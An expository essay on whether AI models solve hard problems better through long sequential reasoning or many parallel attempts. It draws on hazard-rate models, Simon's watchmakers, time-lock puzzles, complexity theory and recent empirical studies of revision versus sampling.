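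s(K) = Σ α (1 − α)^(i−1) ε(K − i + 1)

where i, the block of discovery, runs from 1 to K.

If execution always fits into the block of discovery, the hazard rate is constant and the way the budget is divided makes no difference. If execution takes longer, one long attempt is more likely to succeed than several short ones with the same total budget. Suppose α, the chance of discovery in each block, is 1 percent, and execution takes exactly four blocks, including the block of discovery. With a budget of eight blocks, a single attempt succeeds if discovery comes in any of the first five, a 4.9 percent chance. Two attempts of four blocks have a 2 percent chance, because at least one must make the discovery in its first block. Eight attempts of one block can't succeed because none is long enough to finish execution.

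In the model, short attempts are best when the solver either carries out a strategy at once or never manages it. If an attempt fails at execution, only a new attempt can help.

Hasan and colleagues gave four models a correct strategy of at most 25 words for each of 57 olympiad-level problems, and had each model try every problem three times. GPT-5.5 completed 162 of the 171 proofs within one block and 168 within eight, so it had little trouble with execution. A constant hazard rate therefore predicted its results quite well when it had no strategy, with a typical error of 2.4 proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 within one block and 153 within eight, so many of its proofs needed the extra time even with the strategy. For Opus, the constant rate gave a typical error of 7.2 proofs, and accounting for execution reduced the error to 2.9.

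The researchers also compared continuing an unfinished attempt for one more block with spending that block on a new attempt. Always restarting was the better fixed policy for GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark 1.2, while always continuing was better for GPT-5.4 and Opus. The difference was large only for Muse. In 38 of its 171 unaided runs, Muse stopped early because it could find no more gaps in its own work, though it had never produced a valid proof. More time doesn't help a run that has ended that way, which probably explains much of the advantage of restarts. The longest runs were 1.6 million tokens, so these results are weak evidence about work that lasts for months.

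Someone watching a run can't always tell which case applies. Jain and Vedam imagine a run that hasn't succeeded so far. It may be about to finish on its next step, or it may be of a kind that finishes on the first step or not at all, and so will never finish. The record is the same in both situations. If a fresh attempt of the second kind succeeds half the time, any rule based only on this record loses at least 33 percentage points of success in one of the two situations.

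Accurately detecting runs that will fail helps only if a new run is likely enough to succeed in the remaining time. Suppose half of all runs would succeed if left alone, and a detector flags 90 percent of the failures and 10 percent of the successes. Restarting the flagged runs raises the overall success rate by 35 points if a new run has an 80 percent chance of succeeding in the remaining time, but lowers it by 5 points if a new run has no chance.

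Jain and Vedam tested cutoffs on recorded runs of coding agents. The agents had up to 30 model calls to fix each of seven bugs in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Restarting after 16 calls raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by 2.3 points, but the whole gain came from one failed run, and the gain disappeared when they added 12 more tasks for Luna. The same cutoff lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate by 42 points.

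Averages over many problems can also make restarts look better than they are. Suppose half the problems in a set have a constant 50 percent chance of being solved in any given hour of an attempt, and the other half have a constant 1 percent chance. In the first hour, 26 percent of attempts succeed. In the second, 17 percent of the remaining ones do, and by the tenth hour the figure is about 1 percent. Restarting gains nothing on any of these problems, because the average falls only as the easy ones are solved and drop out. Measured failure rates of AI agents over time can mislead in the same way if the tasks vary in difficulty. Restarts do help when the mixture is of good and bad approaches to a single problem, because a new attempt can take a different approach.

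### Saving each success

The hazard rate rises when an attempt keeps its partial successes. Suppose a solution needs five insights, and each try at an insight works with probability 1/100. If all five have to come right together, the search takes an average of 100^5, or ten billion, attempts. Someone who can save each insight needs about 100 tries for each, or 500 in total.

The length of a run matters even when each run saves its own insights. A single run of 500 tries finds all five insights about 56 percent of the time. If the same 500 tries are split into ten runs that share nothing, the chance that any run finds all five is about 0.15 percent. For short runs, the chance of finding all five grows roughly as the fifth power of the run's length, much like the Weibull case with c = 5.

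The saving can also happen across rounds of parallel runs. Five hundred runs could look for the first insight at once, and at least one would find it 99 percent of the time. Five hundred more could then start from that insight. Five such rounds would all succeed about 97 percent of the time. This search uses 2,500 tries instead of 500, but takes only as long as five tries in a row. If each insight depends on the one before, more machines can't reduce the five rounds to one, and the same is true of computations that must run in order. If the insights are independent, one round is enough, provided somebody collects them.

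The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, used a safe to explain this. Its lock has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a blind search would try fifty billion billion combinations on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a burglar can work on one dial at a time and needs about 50 tries for each, or 500 in all. (It is 50 here because someone turning a dial in order never repeats a setting. Random samples do repeat, so they take 100.)

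Simon also imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts. Customers keep phoning, and each watchmaker has to put down his work to answer. When Tempus does this, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit in his hands.

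If there is a 1 percent chance of a call each time a part is added, Tempus completes about 44 watches per million attempts, while Hora completes about nine of every ten units he starts. Hora has to complete 111 units per watch, but Simon still estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long. That estimate is rough. Tempus handles about 2.3 million parts per completed watch and Hora about 1,200, so the ratio is nearer 2,000.

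Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often things go wrong. If the chance of a call is 0.1 percent per part, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. Likewise, an AI model that makes a mistake or loses its session once in a thousand steps should need saved intermediate results much less than one that does so once in a hundred.

The biologist Richard Dawkins gave a better-known example in the 1980s to show how natural selection differs from pure chance. A monkey with 27 keys, the capital letters and a space, has to type METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters. A random string of that length matches about one time in 10^40 (27^28). Dawkins estimated that a computer trying random strings would need about 10^30 years.

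His program instead started with a random string, copied it many times with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the target, and repeated the process. In three runs it reached the target after 43, 64 and 41 generations, and one version of the program took 11 seconds. This too was hybrid search, because each generation tried many copies in parallel. The gain came from starting each generation with the best string from the previous one.

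### When nobody can hear the click

Dawkins gave his program the answer at the start, and it compared every copy with that answer. He admitted that this was a misleading picture of evolution, which has no distant target. It is also a misleading picture of research, because nobody can measure how closely half a proof resembles a proof that doesn't exist yet. Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but a true result may not help prove the theorem. Similarly, in the puzzle of making 24, the attempt that got nearest to 24 was further from a solution than another attempt.

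Simon's version of the argument requires only that a partial result shows "recognizable progress toward the goal". The five-insight calculation can show how much depends on being able to recognize progress. Suppose a judge accepts every correct insight but also some wrong ones, and an exact verifier can detect mistakes only by checking all five together. If it finds a mistake, the search has to start again from nothing.

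| Wrong insights that the judge accepts | Average tries needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 500 |
| 1% | 7,800 |
| 5% | 630,000 |
| 20% | 94 million |
| 100% | 50 billion |

Suppose each try has a probability p = 1/100 of being correct, and the judge accepts a share a of all tries. Collecting a set of five accepted tries takes 5/a tries on average, and all five are correct with probability (p/a)^5. Getting a fully correct set takes an average of 5a^4/p^5 tries. The last row is the original ten billion attempts, at five tries each.

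Wrong insights are 99 times as common as right ones, so if a judge accepts one in twenty of the wrong ones, about five out of six accepted insights are wrong. The search then takes more than a thousand times as long as with a perfect judge, but with no judge it would take about 80,000 times as long as with this one. People can do better than this in practice, because a failure often gives some clue about which step to replace.

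A wrong step that looks right also changes the hazard rate. A long attempt that builds on it is like the timetable program after a bad early choice, and the longer it goes on without success, the more likely the mistake is near the beginning. Kepler's nested Platonic solids were such a mistake, and he made progress by giving them up. Independent attempts have an advantage here because a mistake in one does not spread to the others.

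Jain and Vedam provide a little direct evidence on how well current models use partial results. They took 38 failed patches for four SymPy bugs, which the agent had fixed only once in 40 runs. They merged pairs of patches automatically and tested 19 of the combinations, but none worked. They then gave a fresh agent all the failed patches for each bug, and it fixed none of the four. However, the agent had only 12 calls per bug, and the patches may have contained nothing worth saving.

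*Expanding LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined restarting a model partway through its reasoning, by keeping the steps up to some point and sampling new continuations from there. A program trained to choose that point did better than choosing evenly among the steps, but it showed no detectable gain over always restarting from the last available steps, which requires no judgement about which steps are good.

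Simon thought human problem solvers rely on rules of thumb about which leads look promising and on memories of similar problems. He also expected more novel problems to take more trial and error.

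## Do some problems require a long chain of steps?

Cryptographers have designed puzzles whose steps have to be done one at a time, like insights that depend on one another. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a set time had passed. A bidder could then seal a bid until the auction closed, or a diarist could lock a diary for fifty years.

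Rivest and colleagues wanted a puzzle that could not be solved faster by using more computers. A key short enough to guess would not work, because computers can divide up the guessing. If one computer needs a year to try every key, a thousand can finish in about nine hours.

They chose repeated squaring. Take a number, square it, divide by a fixed number n and keep the remainder. Then square the remainder, and so on, t times. Starting from 2 with n = 253, ten squarings give

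2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71

(16 squared is 256, which leaves 3.) In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits, t may be in the trillions, and the last number unlocks the message. Extra processors can speed up each squaring a little, but nobody knows how to divide the squarings among them, because each one needs the result of the one before.

The puzzle's setter has a shortcut because they know the two primes whose product is n, here 11 and 23. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. The setter can replace 1,024 with 144, its remainder after division by (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220, because 2^144 leaves the same remainder, 71, when divided by n. Even with a trillion squarings, the setter can still reduce the exponent to less than 220, and the calculation takes fewer than a hundred multiplications. The setter then publishes n and destroys the primes.

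So the chain is long only for people who don't know two numbers, which anyone who can factor n can find. Cryptographers have proved, in a restricted model of computation, that speeding up the squaring at all is as hard as factoring. But factoring may not be hard. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not specify which.

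A faster computer also shortens the wait. Rivest later set a public puzzle, LCS35, that was meant to take 35 years. In his 2019 talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he congratulated the people who had just solved it.

### What theorists have proved

Most long computations are easier to split among processors. Adding up a million numbers takes 999,999 additions but only 20 rounds, because half a million processors can each add a pair, then a quarter of a million can add pairs of the results, and so on. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that with one processor for every logic gate in a circuit, the time depends only on the circuit's depth, which is the length of the longest path from input to output.

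Theorists call a problem efficiently parallel if it can be solved in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a polynomial. The class P contains every problem that a single processor can solve in polynomial time. The hardest of these to parallelise are the *P-complete* problems. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates, given its diagram and inputs. It is easy to work through the gates in order, but there seems to be no easy way to skip ahead.

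Every problem in P can provably be translated, quickly and in parallel, into a circuit value problem, so a fast parallel method for that one problem would give a fast parallel method for all of P. Researchers conjecture that no such method exists. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) describes this conjecture as widely believed and adopts it as an assumption. Nobody has shown that repeated squaring is P-complete, so a shortcut for time-lock puzzles might not disprove the conjecture.

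### When a short chain is a guess

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares long and short *chains of thought*, the text a model writes before its answer. The test uses graphs, sets of points with lines between some of them. The model gets a list of the lines in random order, a starting point and two possible end points, and has to decide which end point is connected to the start. The graph always has two separate pieces with the same shape, so the model has to follow the lines.

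Suppose each piece is a single path of 100 points and the model can look up the neighbours of one point at a time. With 99 lookups, it can follow the path from start to end and determine the answer with certainty. With 49 or fewer, there is always some place where its lookups have not revealed the link on either path. Swapping the two paths at that place would change the right answer but not the results of those lookups, so the model is right exactly half the time. Taking a majority vote among such runs does not improve on this.

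Other graphs have junctions, where the model can take a short path, a long path or a dead end, and can't tell which is which without following them. A chain with room for only the shortest route has to guess correctly every time. It has three options at the start and four at each later junction (one leads back), so its chance of success on a graph with d stages is

1 / (3 × 4^(d−1))

That chance is one in 768 for five stages and about one in 790,000 for ten. A chain at most about four times as long could search the whole piece, so it would not depend on luck.

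Mirtaheri and colleagues' theorem about real transformers, the design behind today's language models, depends on the unproved assumption that TC0 does not contain all of L. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates that include majority votes. L is the class of problems, including graph connectivity, that a computer can solve with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's size. A somewhat stronger statement than this assumption was still open in August 2026, according to *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems.

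Their proof turns a whole array of parallel runs into one shallow circuit:

- A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a TC0 circuit can closely imitate the calculation of one token.
- A chain with a fixed number of tokens is a fixed number of these circuits in a row, which is still a TC0 circuit.
- A majority vote over polynomially many chains adds one more gate.
- The random choices can be replaced by a fixed list that works for every input of a given size.

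If the array solved connectivity, TC0 would contain all of L, which contradicts the assumption that it doesn't. A single chain of polynomial length can solve connectivity with an ordinary search of the graph.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's subtitle, according to which a long chain can be worth "exponentially many" short ones. It shows only that no polynomial number of short chains is enough when their length stays fixed as the graph grows. The exponential gap comes from a simplified model in which a chain can look up only points it has already reached. In this model, if the shortest route has length R, a chain of slightly more than 2R lookups nearly always succeeds. For a majority vote among chains of slightly fewer than 1.5R lookups to succeed, the number of chains must grow exponentially with the number of junctions. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved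 that transformers obey this model.

Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a limit in 2024 without relying on unproven assumptions. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a transformer with L layers cannot apply L functions one after another in a single pass if its "bandwidth" (attention heads × size of each head × numerical precision) is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the length of the prompt. For four layers the exponent is 1/65,536. The theorem would then cover a bandwidth of just 2 only if the prompt had at least 2^65,536 tokens, so it doesn't limit any real model.

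In experiments, Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small transformers on different kinds of worked examples. On five-stage graphs, the model trained on shortest routes never produced a valid path, the one trained on direct but not always shortest paths did so 11 percent of the time, and the one trained on full searches, including wrong turns, always did. On three-stage graphs, repeatedly sampling the models trained on short chains raised their success roughly as the pass@k formula predicts for random guessing. On a similar task, three open models with 32 billion parameters needed about a thousand tokens to beat chance, and voting helped only after that. Once the chains were long enough, drawing extra samples was a more efficient way to improve than lengthening the chains further.

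Sampling many answers can also teach a model to work in longer chains. The researchers took the model trained on direct paths, sampled 500,000 answers, and retrained it on the valid ones, a few of which included a recovery from a wrong turn. After four rounds, its success rate on three-stage graphs rose from 21 to 92 percent, and its chains grew longer.

### How many real tasks are serial?

Liu and colleagues extend the argument beyond graphs. They hypothesize that progress on many important problems in machine learning requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. Their examples include colliding billiard balls, school mathematics, and Rule 110, in which a row of cells changes step by step according to eight simple rules.

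The evidence is strongest for Rule 110 and the billiard balls, because both can simulate any computer. For school mathematics, the evidence is mostly an analogy. A word problem can be drawn as a network of arithmetic steps that resembles a P-complete problem, but P-completeness concerns networks that grow without limit, and a typical word problem has only a few steps. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may solve most cases that occur in practice, or approximate them well enough.

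They also say their hypothesis applies less directly outside P, where the main obstacle is the exponential amount of computation, regardless of the order in which it is done. Their opening example, a hard Sudoku, arguably falls outside P. There is no known polynomial-time method for solving Sudoku grids of any size, though many people could check a finished grid at the same time by each taking one row, column or box.

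Some later work supports the hypothesis. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that a Gemini model used about 47 reasoning tokens for every step of the best plan, however long the plan was. That result only describes how that model worked, though, and a shorter method might still exist. *On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) proves a different kind of exponential gap. In tasks made up of irrevocable choices whose order matters, using fewer rounds can require exponentially more choices.

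*Beyond the Sequentiality Bottleneck* (2026) argues that diffusion language models, which revise many tokens at each step instead of adding one, can solve strictly more problems in T rounds of revision than can be solved by writing T tokens in order. The rounds still follow one another, so the chain is just as long, and the advantage comes from doing more within each step. Liu and colleagues had proved that diffusion models cannot solve inherently serial problems even with unlimited steps, but they assumed that the model settles on an answer of fixed size. The newer paper allows the model extra working space.

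Extra depth can also be wasted. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026), a hundred parallel runs were about 11 points more accurate on one set of puzzles than a single deeper run with the same compute.

### Objects that take a long time to make

Complexity theory is about families of problems that grow without limit. In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure for single objects, such as one particular proof written as a string of symbols. He called it *logical depth*. A string has a depth of at least d, with s bits of significance, if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could itself be compressed by at least s bits. As a formula,

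depth_s(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − |p*| < s }

where U is a universal computer, T(p) is the running time of program p, |p| is its length in bits, and p* is the shortest program that outputs p.

A million zeros are shallow because a tiny program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow because no program is much shorter than one that lists them, and listing is fast. A million cells of Rule 110 after a billion steps are probably deep. A very short program can compute them from the rule and the starting row, but it takes a long time to run. A program that lists the cells is fast but far longer.

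Bennett's *slow growth law* limits how fast depth can appear. According to *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. The deterministic case holds because a shallow string has a quick program, and running that program followed by the fast process is a quick way to make the new string, so the new string is shallow too. A random process can succeed by chance, but it guesses s bits correctly only about once in 2^s tries, which is about once in 10^30 tries for s = 100.

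Bennett gives the example of a bottle of sterile nutrient. The second law of thermodynamics would allow the nutrient to turn into bacteria, since free energy would fall, but the slow growth law makes this extremely unlikely. If someone adds a single bacterium, bacteria quickly fill the bottle.

A language model is more like the bottle with the bacterium in it. Its parameters come from a long series of training updates, each building on the last, and from text that people took centuries to write. The law limits only how much depth a short run is likely to add, so the run can still produce something deep by drawing on what the model already contains.

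Logical depth also differs from the length of a chain. Bennett measures depth by running time, which includes work that many machines could have shared, so a string may be deep only because finding it required a search through a trillion candidates. Such a search is ideal for a laboratory that wants to save calendar time, because it can test the candidates in parallel.

### Trying every program

In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search that needs no insight, provided a program can check the answers. It runs every possible program side by side and gives a program of l bits a share of about 2^(−l) of the computing time. If some program of l bits finds the answer in t steps, including the check, the whole search takes at most about

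2^l × t

steps. If the program is 20 bits long and takes an hour, one machine needs about 120 years, and a million machines need about an hour. With 100 bits the search takes 10^30 machine-hours, and a useful program is usually much longer than that. A language model helps because it is a better guide to which programs are worth trying than their length is. If it proposes the right one with probability q, the search takes about t/q steps.

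More machines can reduce the factor 2^l but not t. If the right program takes ten years, it still takes ten years when every other program runs in parallel. The search can finish sooner only if a different program produces the answer faster. Such a program always exists, because some program just prints the answer, but finding that program means guessing the answer.

A time-lock puzzle can be solved by a long chain of squarings or by guessing its key. Rivest and colleagues suggested a 160-bit key, which has about 10^48 possible values whether the puzzle is meant to last a month or a century. A puzzle with a trillion squarings takes 10^12 steps to solve by squaring. Guessing keys in parallel could open it almost at once, but would take roughly 10^36 times as much work.

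Guessing can also replace the chain, but Liu and colleagues note that the number of guesses generally grows exponentially with the chain's length. In the small puzzle above, if somebody writes down guesses for all ten remainders, ten people can check one squaring each at the same time. But ten random guesses would all be correct only about once in 10^24 tries.

Guessing looks most promising when the answer is short. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The 44,850 pairs in a proposed group can all be checked at once, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every one. Fortnow and most of his colleagues believe that no efficient method exists for problems like this, a conjecture known as P ≠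 NP.

Similarly, Lean can check a short proof quickly, but there may be almost no chance of guessing that proof without the years of work that led to it.

### How deep is an open problem?

None of these theorems sets a minimum time for any particular open problem. They concern the hardest cases in an infinite family of problems, and for a single true-or-false question there is always a short program that prints the correct answer. Logical depth applies to a single proof, but no general method can calculate it, because that would require finding shortest programs.

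Researchers instead have the longest chain that somebody happened to need, and a better idea can shorten it drastically, as knowing the two primes does for a time-lock puzzle. Even very well-studied calculations can turn out to need less computation than expected. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI's AI has found that the Fourier transform can be computed with roughly N × √(log N) gates of a certain kind, fewer than the N × log N of the standard method from the 1960s. The AI also proved that no circuit of such gates can do substantially better. Proofs like this are about the total number of gates, not the number of steps in a row, but they suggest that the conjectures about parallel computation may not stay open for long.

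*Danus* (2026) describes AI agents that share a growing collection of verified facts. In one run, seven agents established 3,157 facts in five days, 664 of which supported the final theorem. This was hybrid search, and *Danus* comments that width alone "buys many short arguments rather than one long one". How much time extra agents could have saved depends on the longest chain of dependent facts among the 664. If that chain were 20 facts long, enough agents could in principle have finished in 20 rounds, but if it were 600 long, extra agents would have saved very little time.

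Even experts can only guess how many steps an unsolved problem requires. Fortnow doesn't expect a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime. He compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the Moon: "There's just too much to do on the way." Eight days earlier, Aaronson had written that he felt, for the first time, that such a proof was not far off.

One reader replied to Fortnow that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months or days. Whether this answers Fortnow depends on how the AI does it. A thousand copies working separately at human speed for a month do 83 years of work in total, but none of them follows a chain of reasoning longer than a month. If one model instead reasoned a thousand times faster than a person, it could complete in that month a chain that would take a person 83 years.

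## Which does better when models get equal compute?

Researchers can't work out from theory how long a chain of reasoning an open problem needs, so they run experiments on problems with known answers. They give a model a fixed amount of compute, have it either make independent attempts or revise its earlier ones, and count how many problems it gets right.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran one of the early comparisons in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 problems from MATH. Simply asking models of that time to correct themselves did little good, so the researchers trained their model to revise its answers. They sampled 64 answers to each training problem and built sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, preferring wrong answers whose text resembled the right answer.

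When both methods produced the same number of answers, revising narrowly beat starting again. But the model had been trained to revise only wrong answers, and about 38 percent of the right answers it revised became wrong. Snell and colleagues therefore used a vote or a learned scoring model to choose among all the answers in a chain of revisions, instead of always submitting the last one.

The best way to divide the compute depended on a problem's difficulty, measured by how often the model succeeded in 2,048 attempts. With 128 answers per problem, easier problems did best with one long chain of revisions, and harder ones did best with several shorter chains. This is probably because a first attempt at an easy problem is often nearly right and needs only a repair, whereas a hard problem may need a different approach. Matching the division to the difficulty beat ordinary best-of-n with as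 little as a quarter of the compute (64 answers instead of 256), not counting the compute used for the 2,048 attempts. On the hardest problems, extra compute helped very little however it was used.

### The same exam, opposite results

Later studies mostly used newer models with no special training in revision, and their results conflict. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested five open models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the high-school math competition, and on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. Each model made 3, 6 or 9 attempts at every question, with up to 4,096 tokens per attempt. The attempts either were independent or could build on the reasoning of earlier ones, and a vote among them decided the answer.

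Sequential attempts scored higher than parallel ones in 43 of the 45 combinations of model, test and number of attempts. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025 with six attempts, where it solved 23 of the 30 problems sequentially and 9 in parallel. Some of the paper's smaller gaps are doubtful. GPT-OSS-120B has a sequential score of 66.7 percent on AIME 2024 in the main results, but in a separate comparison it scores at most 56.7 percent with any voting method, the same as its parallel score. The Qwen figures, which show the widest gaps, match in both places.

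In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found instead that parallel sampling did better than sequential sampling on both AIME 2025 and 167 programming problems. They tested Gemini 2.5 and several smaller open models, allowed much longer reasoning in each attempt, and compared the two approaches at an equal number of solutions, up to eight.

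Gu and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap by changing one thing at a time. The sequential runs had submitted their last solution, so the researchers gave them the same voting or testing as the parallel runs. This narrowed the gap in some cases but did not close it, and with a perfect verifier the gap sometimes grew. To check whether long inputs confuse the models, they also put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before each programming problem, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did no worse.

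The best remaining explanation was that models explore less once they have seen an earlier answer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could see all its previous solutions, its reasoning eventually shrank to fewer than 2,000 tokens on average, and its solutions became more alike. On one AIME problem where the correct answer was 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as its seventh and eighth answers, with almost the same faulty argument both times.

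The sequential runs involved less reasoning, so they used less compute to produce the same number of solutions. This difference may explain part of the parallel lead, but probably not all of it. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) held the number of tokens equal and still found that parallel sampling raised coverage much more than repeated revision did for two open models.

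Sharma and Chopra limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens, which may explain much of their opposite result. As with proofs too long for one block, if a problem needs 10,000 tokens, every independent attempt runs out before finishing, but six attempts in sequence have 24,576 tokens in total.

Better feedback also changes the result. Gu and colleagues gave the sequential runs error messages from the hidden tests that decided the final score. With these messages, sequential runs caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter model. Nobody has such messages for a new problem, but the experiment suggests that revision works much better when each round gives the model new information.

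### Two puzzles with different winners

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what each had learned. The tasks were CountDown, a version of the make-24 puzzle that uses other numbers and targets, and Sudoku with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

For each puzzle, one model learned from complete records of a search, including the dead ends, so it could backtrack within a single long answer. Another learned only from correct solutions and made many independent attempts. An exact checker counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded.

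Qin and colleagues held the number of arithmetic operations equal, not the number of tokens, because tokens in a long answer cost more. In their estimate, writing T tokens costs

L × (a × T + d × T(T + 1)/2)

where L is the number of layers in the model, a is the fixed work per token in each layer, and d is the width of the model. The second term grows roughly with the square of T because each new token has to be compared with all the earlier ones. For their CountDown model, one answer of 4,096 tokens costs about 39 percent more than eight answers of 512 tokens.

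Parallel attempts did better than backtracking on CountDown but worse on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues suspected that search depth explained the difference, since CountDown with four numbers takes three moves and a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill. To test this, they joined two CountDown puzzles so that the model had to reach one target before starting on the next. The lead of parallel attempts shrank, and in some cases backtracking did better. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. This reduced backtracking's lead for a model with 38 million parameters, but the result for a smaller model was unclear.

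Training also affected the outcome. The CountDown search records came from a program that solved only 57 percent of the puzzles, and the backtracking model learned to copy its searches. Making the model larger did not help. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers instead of copying, the backtracking model solved nearly 70 percent. The same training raised the other model's success on a single attempt but made extra samples less useful, as happened with larger models.

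### How revision gets stuck

Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, gave a precise account of how a chain of revisions stops making progress. They call whatever a method carries from one step to the next, such as its latest answer, its *state*. An *attractor* is a set of states A that meets three conditions:

- From any state in A, the next state falls outside A with probability less than ε₀.
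- There is a larger set of states containing A from which the method reaches A, after some number of steps, with probability greater than 1 − ε₁.
- No smaller set inside A is itself an attractor.

With ε₀ and ε₁ both set to 0.1, a run that enters an attractor has at least a 90 percent chance of staying there at each step. This helps if the attractor contains the right answer, but it can also keep a run on a wrong answer that it could otherwise have improved.

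Rance and colleagues tested three ways of building on earlier answers. In *reasoning cache*, the model summarises its last attempt and uses the summary to answer again. In *self-refine*, it criticises and then revises its last answer. In *recursive self-aggregation*, a form of hybrid search, it keeps 12 answers at a time and writes each of the next 12 after reading three of the current ones, chosen at random.

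The researchers tested these methods with three open models and three sets of problems, for 27 combinations in all. The sets contained 400 olympiad questions, 39 harder competition questions and 100 questions about games. Each method and the parallel baseline had 60 attempts at each problem. To find attractors, the researchers grouped answers with similar reasoning and counted how often a run moved from one group to another.

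On average, 53.8 percent of the runs entered an attractor within their first four states. The share ranged from 23.3 percent to 88.7 percent and was usually highest for recursive self-aggregation. On the olympiad questions, runs solved few new problems after entering an attractor.

Many of these attractors did no harm. The researchers compared pairs of runs by the same model and method on the same problem, where both runs ended in attractors. In 15.4 percent of these pairs, one run was stuck among wrong answers while the other had reached a right one. They calculated that escaping these traps would raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points. The gain could be larger because both runs in a pair can be stuck on wrong answers.

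To keep runs from getting trapped, the software picked one of the three models at random before each call, on the theory that an answer that traps one model may not trap another. The share of runs trapped within four states fell from 53.0 percent with only the strongest model, GPT OSS 120B, to 31.8 percent with the mixture.

On one olympiad question, a weaker model's wrong answer helped a stronger model find the right one. GPT OSS 120B kept answering 17,424, using an argument that was correct except that it included some even numbers it should have left out. Gemma 3 12B, the weaker model, answered 132, which was further from the correct answer but came from a different approach. When GPT OSS had to reconcile the two, it identified the inconsistency, moved to another wrong answer, and then reached the correct one, 69,169. Rance and colleagues chose this example by hand, so it doesn't show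 how often a weaker model helps. Raising the temperature or rewording the question brought no clear improvement.

With the mixture, the three sequential methods found right answers to an average of 3.3 percentage points more problems than 60 parallel attempts by the same mixture. Sixty parallel attempts by GPT OSS 120B alone did slightly better than the mixture's, and the sequential methods' average advantage over them was about 1.9 points. This second comparison favors the parallel side, which gets three times as many calls to the best model.

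These figures measure coverage. The mixture's final answers were less accurate than those of GPT OSS alone, because switching models also replaces some correct answers with wrong ones. Rance and colleagues therefore tried using the weaker models occasionally at the start and phasing them out by the end. With this schedule, recursive self-aggregation was 2.2 points more accurate on the olympiad questions than with GPT OSS alone, and slightly cheaper.

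Switching models did not help on ARC AGI 1, a set of visual pattern puzzles, where GPT OSS alone solved more problems than the mixture with all three methods. Runs got trapped less often on these puzzles, and the researchers suggest this is because the puzzles give a model no clear rule it could use to convince itself that a wrong answer is right. They tested none of the leading companies' best models.

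### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in what they held equal, how they judged success, and whether the model had learned to revise.

| Study | Held equal | How it judged success | Trained to revise? | Which was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | Number of answers | Vote or learned scorer | Yes | Sequential, narrowly; a mix on hard problems |
| *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* | Tokens | Coverage | No | Parallel |
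| Qin and colleagues | Arithmetic operations | Exact checker | Yes | Parallel on CountDown, sequential on Sudoku |
| Sharma and Chopra | Limit on tokens | Vote | No | Sequential |
| Gu and colleagues | Number of solutions | Vote or tests | No | Parallel |
| Rance and colleagues | Number of attempts | Coverage | No | Neither consistently with one model; sequential with a mixture |

Varied attempts increase coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right. Suppose independent attempts give the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time. Six attempts include the right answer about 88 percent of the time, but the wrong answer usually wins a vote, and adding more attempts makes that more likely. If revision raises the chance of a right answer to 60 percent, the right answer can win the vote even if the attempts are so similar that they add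 little coverage.

How attempts were judged can't explain all the differences in results, because Sharma and Chopra used votes on AIME 2025, and so did Gu and colleagues. The attempts in the two studies differed greatly in length, which probably matters more when comparing them.

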